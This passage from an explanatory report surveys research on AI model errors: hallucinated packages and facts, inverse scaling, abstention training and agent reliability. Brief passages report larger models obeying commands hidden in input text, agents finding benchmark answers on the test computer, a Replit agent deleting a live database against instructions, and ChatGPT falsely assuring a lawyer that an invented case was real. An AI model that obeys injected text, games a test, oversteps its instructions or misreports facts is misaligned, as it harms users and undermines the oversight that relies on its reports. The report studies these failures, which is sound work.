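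These groups differ in age as well as size, since the small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026. All the models up to 32 billion weights also ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. Two OpenAI models with the same training recipe, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, allow a cleaner comparison. Both failed on 46% of all requests. The larger one failed slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent things (80% against 79%).

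Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, and its results depended heavily on the question. On Churilov's ordinary programming questions, fewer than 5% of the packages it named were invented. But when a request itself named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, the model complied all 22 times.

Newer models probably still invent package names because hardly any text records that a particular package was never published, whereas textbooks repeatedly state the famous impossibility results. A model can learn those results directly, but to reject a false package name it has to detect that the name is absent from millions of real ones. Training also tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

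The failures in this study also clustered. Thirty-three of the 270 requests caused at least 16 of the 17 models to fail, and the wording of a request mattered more than which model answered it. The models failed only 14% of the time when a request misspelled a real package name, but 94% of the time when it named a correctly spelled fictional npm package. They also failed more often when requests were phrased as routine documentation work than when the same kinds of request were phrased as a learner's question (64% against 43%). But the results support Schneier and Sanders on the lack of warning signs, since in 66% of the failures the model presented its code with full confidence and no caveat.

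MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model that reasons at length, was the exception. It failed on only 31% of the plausible but nonexistent things. But on 28 of its 361 prompts, including eight that were possible, it used its whole text allowance on reasoning and never answered. With eight times the allowance, it answered 23 of those but not the other five.

### When larger models did worse

Some errors have become more common as language models got bigger, a pattern known as inverse scaling. A public contest in 2022 offered prizes for tasks that showed this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. People find nearly all of the winning tasks easy.

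One task asked for a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" and ending in "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Another redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. These errors look a lot like the slips that Reason described, in which a familiar routine replaces the intended action, and a larger model has learned the routine more thoroughly.

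Other winning tasks contained an easier task that a model could do by mistake. The smallest models guessed when asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Larger models had learned that beagles are dogs but overlooked the "not", so they did worse than chance.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) replied with tests of PaLM, a Google model with about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. With PaLM included, performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, and rose throughout on one. It still declined steadily on the other four, but adding a single worked example to the prompt ended that decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggested that a medium-sized model is capable enough to be misled by the easier task, while a large one can ignore it and do the real task.

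Performance that has started to improve can still end up poor. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. GPT-4, which came later, was nearly perfect at a logic task that most earlier large models had failed, but did worse than chance on the altered quotations. These models are all obsolete now, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same tasks, but they are still a good reason not to extend a trend from a few releases to the next one. On one of the prize tasks, models first got better at copying out a text, then got worse because, as they became better at following instructions, they began to obey commands hidden in the text.

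The effect still appears in ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 4% to 11% of the problems in five standard benchmarks. Some of those results may be due to chance, since weaker models will happen to do better on a few problems out of hundreds.

### When longer reasoning adds errors

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This generally makes them more accurate, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which it makes them less accurate, described in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model was told that the user had an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, and 85–90% right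 when it reasoned at length.

DeepSeek R1 did much worse. The researchers had it answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less. The questions were the same at every length, so harder questions cannot explain R1's fall.

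Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, which mattered most, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Such cases seem fairly narrow. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests held up with longer reasoning, and the old contest tasks showed little decline. The effect also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 93.3% on medium-length answers and 44.4% on the longest tenth, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's was 84.4% on its longest tenth. This comparison mixes different problems, so R1's longest answers may be long partly because the problems were hard.

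### Which errors scale removes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how size changes the mixture of systematic and random errors. They had models answer each question at least 30 times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. The share that comes from variance ranges from 0, if the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

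Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but at least as random on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy. In every model tested, errors were also more random when the reasoning was longer.

Scale therefore works best on errors that the training text can correct, such as the belief that an algorithm exists when it is famously impossible. It also removes some errors that come from half-understanding a task, though these can get worse before they get better. It does much less to reduce false names that look real, because little text contradicts them, and it can strengthen a habit that the model must break to do a particular task. On easy work, more of a larger model's remaining errors will be ones it repeats every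 time, so asking it again will not expose them.

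## Confident wrong answers to factual questions

A hallucination is a false statement or invented item that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthday, a made-up court case or an invented package name. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. A user would have to ask more than once to notice the problem, because each answer was a precise date with no warning.

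Language models often guess when they don't know a fact, such as a person's birthday, instead of leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer two explanations, one about the first stage of training and the other about the tests developers use to judge the finished model.

### How true text can produce false statements

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text with the same probabilities as its training text. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that every statement in that text is true. They compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into true and false.

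In the sorting test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be tested this way because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods, the model classifies a statement as true when its probability is above 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the model gives 100 of the 1,000 falsehoods a probability of more than 1 in 1,000. It has then misjudged 10% of the false half of the test, or 5% of the whole test. When the same model writes, it will produce one of those 100 falsehoods at least 10% of the time, so its error rate in writing is at least double its error rate in sorting.

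True statements that fall below the line have the same effect. If they make up 10% of the training text, a model that matches the text's overall frequencies will also spend about 10% of its own probability below the line. Most of that goes to falsehoods, since there are so many more of them. Adding the two cases together gives the general result:

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of truths ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

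The ratio of truths to falsehoods is tiny for a fact such as a birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is how much the model and the training text differ in the total probability above the line. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities above the line up or down would make it fit the text better.

Some facts are very hard to tell from falsehoods because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from rules and examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much remains unseen from the things that appear only once in a sample. If 20 of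 a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. The exact formula for the model's minimum error rate subtracts some small corrections, and for birthdays, with a billion training examples, the two main ones are about half a percentage point each.

This source of error does not necessarily shrink as the training text grows. More text repeats some facts often enough for the model to learn them, but it also adds new people who appear only once.

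Better models do make fewer errors of other kinds. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theory does not imply that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their limit applies to models trained to match a body of text, and developers train those models further before release. That further training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, which leaves the question of why it so often hasn't.

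### When "I don't know" is the better answer

Kalai and colleagues blame confident wrong answers on how benchmarks are graded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

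Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right by luck and 36 wrong. If the test counts only correct answers, the model that guesses wins by 64 points to 60, and a developer who trains models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. The instructions would also name a confidence level t, such as 75%, and ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above that level. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points.

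If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 75%, the average score would be zero.

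| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5 (lose 1 point) | t = 0.75 (lose 3 points) | t = 0.9 (lose 9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 3-point penalty, the cautious model in the earlier example still scores 60, while the guesser scores 64 − 108 = −44.

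People also bluff in exams, but Kalai and colleagues note that they learn the value of admitting uncertainty elsewhere, "in the school of hard knocks". A clerk who invents a customer's birthday will probably soon be embarrassed by the mistake. A model remains in exam-like conditions unless its developer builds a similar penalty for invented answers into its training.

The argument about grading incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not show that changing the grading would make a model hallucinate less. They also warn that access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise a model's score when its search finds nothing.

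Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has gone some way towards their proposal. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the company's main index to accuracy on factual questions and another 5% to how often a model abstains instead of answering wrongly on the questions it doesn't get right. Under those weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and abstains on the rest would raise its score by guessing on one more question only if that guess had a better than 56% chance of being right.

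### More right answers and more wrong ones

A test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately can distinguish ignorance from bluffing. Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

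OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a newer model that hallucinated more. OpenAI's system card for o3, published in April 2025, compared it with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o1 got 47% of them right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. If the models declined to answer the rest, then among the questions each model failed to get right, o1 gave a false answer to 30% and o3 to 80%.

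In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, although it got no more questions right.

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a harder test, AA-Omniscience, that November, with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and programming. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and most models scored below zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led at first with 4.8, mainly because of its low hallucination rate, but Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the new leader answered 14 percentage points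 more of the questions correctly than Grok 4, previously the most accurate model. But its hallucination rate was 88%, so when it did not know an answer, it usually gave a false one.

The best net score then climbed quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40 in June, 7 points above the previous leader, and attributed the gain mostly to higher accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in the last results before Artificial Analysis revised the test in October.

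Higher accuracy did not always come with fewer confident wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, got 67.2% of the questions right, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates for two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon. Their rates, 4% and 11%, were the lowest on the revised test. In the table below, the numbers of wrong answers and of questions without a full answer are calculated from the published scores and percentages, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

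| Model | Test | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | No full answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30% |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

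Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under right-or-wrong grading, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon scores 59. When a wrong answer loses one point, Carbon leads 54 to 46, and when it loses three points, Carbon leads by about 45 to 2. A company might reasonably choose Fable 5.1 to suggest ideas for a quiz, but not to fill in customer records.

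The revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones. Still, the drop from Gemini 3 Pro's 88% to the Gemini 4 models' 4% and 11% is much too large to come from a change of questions. Confident wrong answers from at least one developer's models became far less common within about a year.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older test, 1%, but it is a tiny model that could hardly have known many of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon probably also gave up some correct answers to reach its 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right.

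None of these models could look anything up during the test, and Artificial Analysis chose hard questions on purpose, so the hallucination rates don't predict how often a chatbot with web search will mislead somebody who asks about the weather or the capital of France. They are more useful for comparing releases. The number of right answers has mostly risen from one release to the next, while the tendency to answer without knowing has risen or fallen depending on how each developer trained its model.

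### Training a model to abstain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026; first released December 2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train that tendency out of a model. They used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, far smaller than leading commercial models, and trained it only on mathematics problems.

They began with the rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Each training problem came with a confidence level t, and a wrong answer lost t/(1−t) points. The rule is sound, but the model evidently couldn't learn the intended behavior from it. The model abstained more often in general, even when a wrong answer lost no points, and barely adjusted to the confidence level in the prompt.

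So they had the model state a confidence p with each answer instead, and left it to the software to withhold any answer whose confidence was below the user's chosen level. The reward was

2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

The model scores highest on average under this rule when it states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30% and it states 90%, it gets 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it averages 0.09, the highest average possible with that chance of being right. The rule also rewards accuracy, since a model that has a 90% chance of being right and states 90% averages 0.81.

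Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA, although it had never trained on factual questions. They measured calibration error, where 0 is perfect, and discrimination, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Right on SimpleQA | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
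| Qwen3 4B after this training | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in calibration, but a calibration error of 0.46 is bad. Only 5.8% of the small model's answers were right, so its stated confidence must still have averaged about 50%. Wu and colleagues also describe it as on a par with Grok 4, which is generous to their model. GPT-5 was far better calibrated than all three.

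The improvement in discrimination is more impressive. It rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on a subject the model had never practiced, although the training taught it no new facts. On hard mathematics problems, which the model had practiced, discrimination reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5. The model also solved slightly more of those problems than a copy trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards (39.5% against 36.1%). A model therefore seems able to get better at recognizing its mistakes without getting much better at avoiding them.

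### Wrong answers that carry no doubt

Even good training of this kind depends on the model having some sign of doubt. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the most readily available sign, the probability that a model assigns to the words of its own answer. They had six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights answer factual questions and, without telling the models which answers were right, trained them to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers had the lowest probabilities.

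Before training, 44.5% of the answers from the largest Llama model were wrong. Afterwards 16.4% were wrong, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. Assuming that the model answered every question before training, its wrong answers fell from about 45 to 6 per 100 questions and its right answers from about 55 to 32. That would be an excellent trade for some uses, but too large a loss of right answers for others.

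When the researchers instead trained the models more on the low-confidence questions, the share of wrong answers stayed about the same. The extra training did not supply the missing facts, although they could use the same questions to teach a model when to decline to answer.

The method could not catch wrong answers with high probabilities. When the researchers broke down the remaining errors, they found that 36% of all the questions got a wrong answer that was too confident for the signal to flag. They must have used a looser cut-off there than in the comparison above, in which no model answered more than 38% of the questions, so the exact share would vary with the cut-off. But a stricter cut-off can remove such errors only by withholding many right answers as well. The training may even entrench these errors, because it teaches the model to imitate its own confident answers.

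Errors were also two to three times as common for the least-known quarter of subjects as for the best-known quarter. The largest Llama model had error rates of 89% and 32%. This fits the theory about facts that appear only once, though a model isn't always unsure about a rare subject. It may be very sure of a wrong answer because it has read a false claim many times or confused an obscure person with a famous one of the same name.

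Larger models also give wrong answers confidently. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite a study in which frontier models hallucinated on 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even when they did. Hu and colleagues add that teaching a model to say "I don't know" can lead it to withhold things it does know, while training it only on right answers pushes it to guess.

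A model's remaining errors are much like the slips of a skilled worker who has stopped looking at the result. Someone checking the model's work has good reason to check answers it gives with low confidence, but much less reason to skip those it gives with high confidence.

### Invented cases in court filings

Language models are likely to invent legal citations. Thousands of cases have names in the same form, each with its own volume and page numbers, and a particular case may appear in the training text only once or not at all.

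In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking ChatGPT was a poor check because it was the source of the error. Looking the case up in a legal database would have exposed the error within minutes.

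The fine made headlines around the world, but such filings continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It grew from roughly 120 cases in May 2025 to around 500 that November. This growth alone does not show that the models were getting worse, or even that they were failing to improve.

The count can't show that, because it depends on several things besides the models:

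cases found = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody corrects before filing × share that a court notices and records

Suppose lawyers use AI for 1,000 filings in one year, and 2% of those contain an invented citation that nobody corrects. That makes 20 bad filings, and if courts notice a quarter of them, the database gains five cases. Two years later, lawyers use AI for 20,000 filings, and better models have cut the share to 0.5%. That makes 100 bad filings. Judges and opposing lawyers have learned what to look for and now catch half of them, so the database gains 50 cases. The count has gone up tenfold even though the error rate has fallen by three quarters.

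All of these numbers are invented, but each change has probably happened to some extent. Far more people use AI for legal work than in 2023, including people who represent themselves and have no access to a lawyer's databases. Courts and opponents are also more suspicious. Even if everyone who was caught once never repeated the mistake, new users who had not yet learned to check would keep arriving, just as newly licensed teenagers keep the total number of beginners' crashes up.

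A rising count doesn't show that the error rate has fallen, either. Measuring the rate requires knowing the total number of filings or tasks. Artificial Analysis runs one test where the total is known, using 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Three AI judges check each document a model produces against the task's source files, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. The headline score also reflects other failures, so it isn't a hallucination rate. But every model gets the same number of tasks, so a count of the hallucinations would show whether new releases hallucinated less.

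## The same agent given the same task several times

Two hypothetical agents handle refund requests, and each gets 90% of them right. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it misreads one kind of request. If a tester runs each request once, the agents get about the same score. If the tester runs each request five times, Agent A will probably fail some requests on one run and get them right on another, while Agent B will fail the same requests all five times.

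| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Requests right on all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Requests right on at least one of five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Agent A passes all five runs only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Its errors are random, so it is the better choice when software can check every attempt and keep a good one, such as code with tests. Agent B is the better choice for work that nobody checks because its errors are systematic, so the company can find out which tickets it gets wrong and send those to a person.

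The last row is a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, then for that task

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. For Agent A, 2 × 0.9 − 1 is 0.8, and 0.8² is 0.64. In a test with five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so a high score means little unless the agent is also accurate. Five runs are few enough to flatter an inconsistent agent. One that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0.

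### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

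Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, which left differences from sources such as rounding and server load. They then changed the conditions:

- They reworded each task in five ways that imitate how people really type, with requests such as "latest census pls".
- They made 20% of the agent's tool calls run into faults such as timeouts and server errors.
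- They changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without confirming the customer's identity.

### What two years of releases changed

The scores come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The best possible score on every measure below is 1, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

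| Measure | Range across the 15 agents | Change over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | Little improvement |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | Some improvement on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
| Coping with faults | 0.81–1.00 | Already near the maximum for most |
| Coping with reworded requests | 0.76–0.96 | Modest improvement in the latest models |
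| Keeping to the rules | 0.67–0.99 | Clear improvement |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score, which excludes rule-keeping, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

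The gap is real, but the scoring exaggerates it. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed the same tasks every time. When an agent like that improves, it starts to solve some tasks on only some runs, so its consistency can fall even as it becomes more useful. The eight agents with accuracy between 44% and 72% scored only 0.55 to 0.73, while the four most accurate, at 75% to 80%, scored 0.81 to 0.87. Consistency seems to dip and then recover as accuracy rises, rather than plateau, although these scores come from different models and not from one model improving.

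Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Early versions of the study reported consistency scores that were too low. A mistake in the formula scored a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so a task with four successes out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA in a file on the test computer or in copies of the test online. They fixed both problems before publishing the final version.

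The agents coped better with broken tools than with a casually worded request, but the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries each faulty call up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls would fail for good (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). Rewording mattered most on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

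The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, and most of the remaining violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

Earlier models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed. The confidence of newer models, Claude models in particular, was closer to their true success rates. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still badly overconfident. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate better but were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

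The most accurate agent on the tracker had a respectable calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than chance. A supervisor who rechecked its least confident work would catch hardly more mistakes than one who rechecked tasks at random.

GPT-5 scored 0.84 for discrimination on the short factual questions described earlier, so an agent's confidence may be a less reliable sign of success on a long task than on a single factual question. Both figures come from models reporting their own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues chose that method because most customers can't see a model's internal probabilities, and another method might give better results.

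### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as A and B do, as long as that accuracy is below 100%. An agent that gets everything right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Some people therefore object that reliability needs no separate measurement, since it will arrive with enough capability. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it.

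The formula for consistency implies that an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)² over many runs. Accuracy of 80% guarantees a consistency of only 0.36, while 95% guarantees 0.81 and 99% guarantees 0.96. The objection is therefore right about consistency only for agents that hardly ever fail.

The link with accuracy is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent with 99% accuracy can be perfectly calibrated and still give no sign of which answer in a hundred is wrong. Its accuracy also doesn't limit how bad that mistake is. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

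They also argue that near-perfect accuracy will stay out of reach because people keep designing harder benchmarks. This is less convincing for a company whose task stays the same. Refund requests, for example, don't get harder when a new benchmark appears, so an agent might get close to perfect at handling them within a few releases. The researchers also acknowledge that not every job needs consistency. Someone asking for slogan ideas wouldn't want the same five every time.

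### Evidence that agents fail much less than they did

The Princeton results can make progress look slower than it has been. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

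By the formula above, an agent with a 2.5% success rate has an outcome consistency of at least 0.90, because it fails nearly every task every time. At a 41.3% success rate, the minimum is 0.03. The newer agent may well be less consistent, though any customer would still prefer it. But a customer who relied on it without checking would get substandard work on more than half of such projects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked progress for longer. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can run.

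METR (2026), in a March post about its statistics, gives the curve it fits to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's summary, lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below applies the curve to those horizons.

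| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Failures on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 21% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 9% |

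The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and METR says the two have grown at very similar rates. Metavert takes this to mean that the gap is not closing, which is true of the ratio. Reliability can still improve, because if both horizons double, the agent fails less often on a task of any fixed length. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated failure rate on a one-hour task fell from 23% to 9% in about five months.

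But a longer 50% horizon does not guarantee this. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but would have failed about as often on a one-hour task. All these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

METR's data also include repeated runs of the same tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks averaged 50%, roughly two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved, where running it again would not have helped.

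The growth has continued since. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's January update (METR, 2026). In November 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the assessment, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

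Progress was weaker on work that software can't check. METR had models design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A falling error rate in programming is therefore poor evidence that errors are falling in jobs that consist mainly of judgment.

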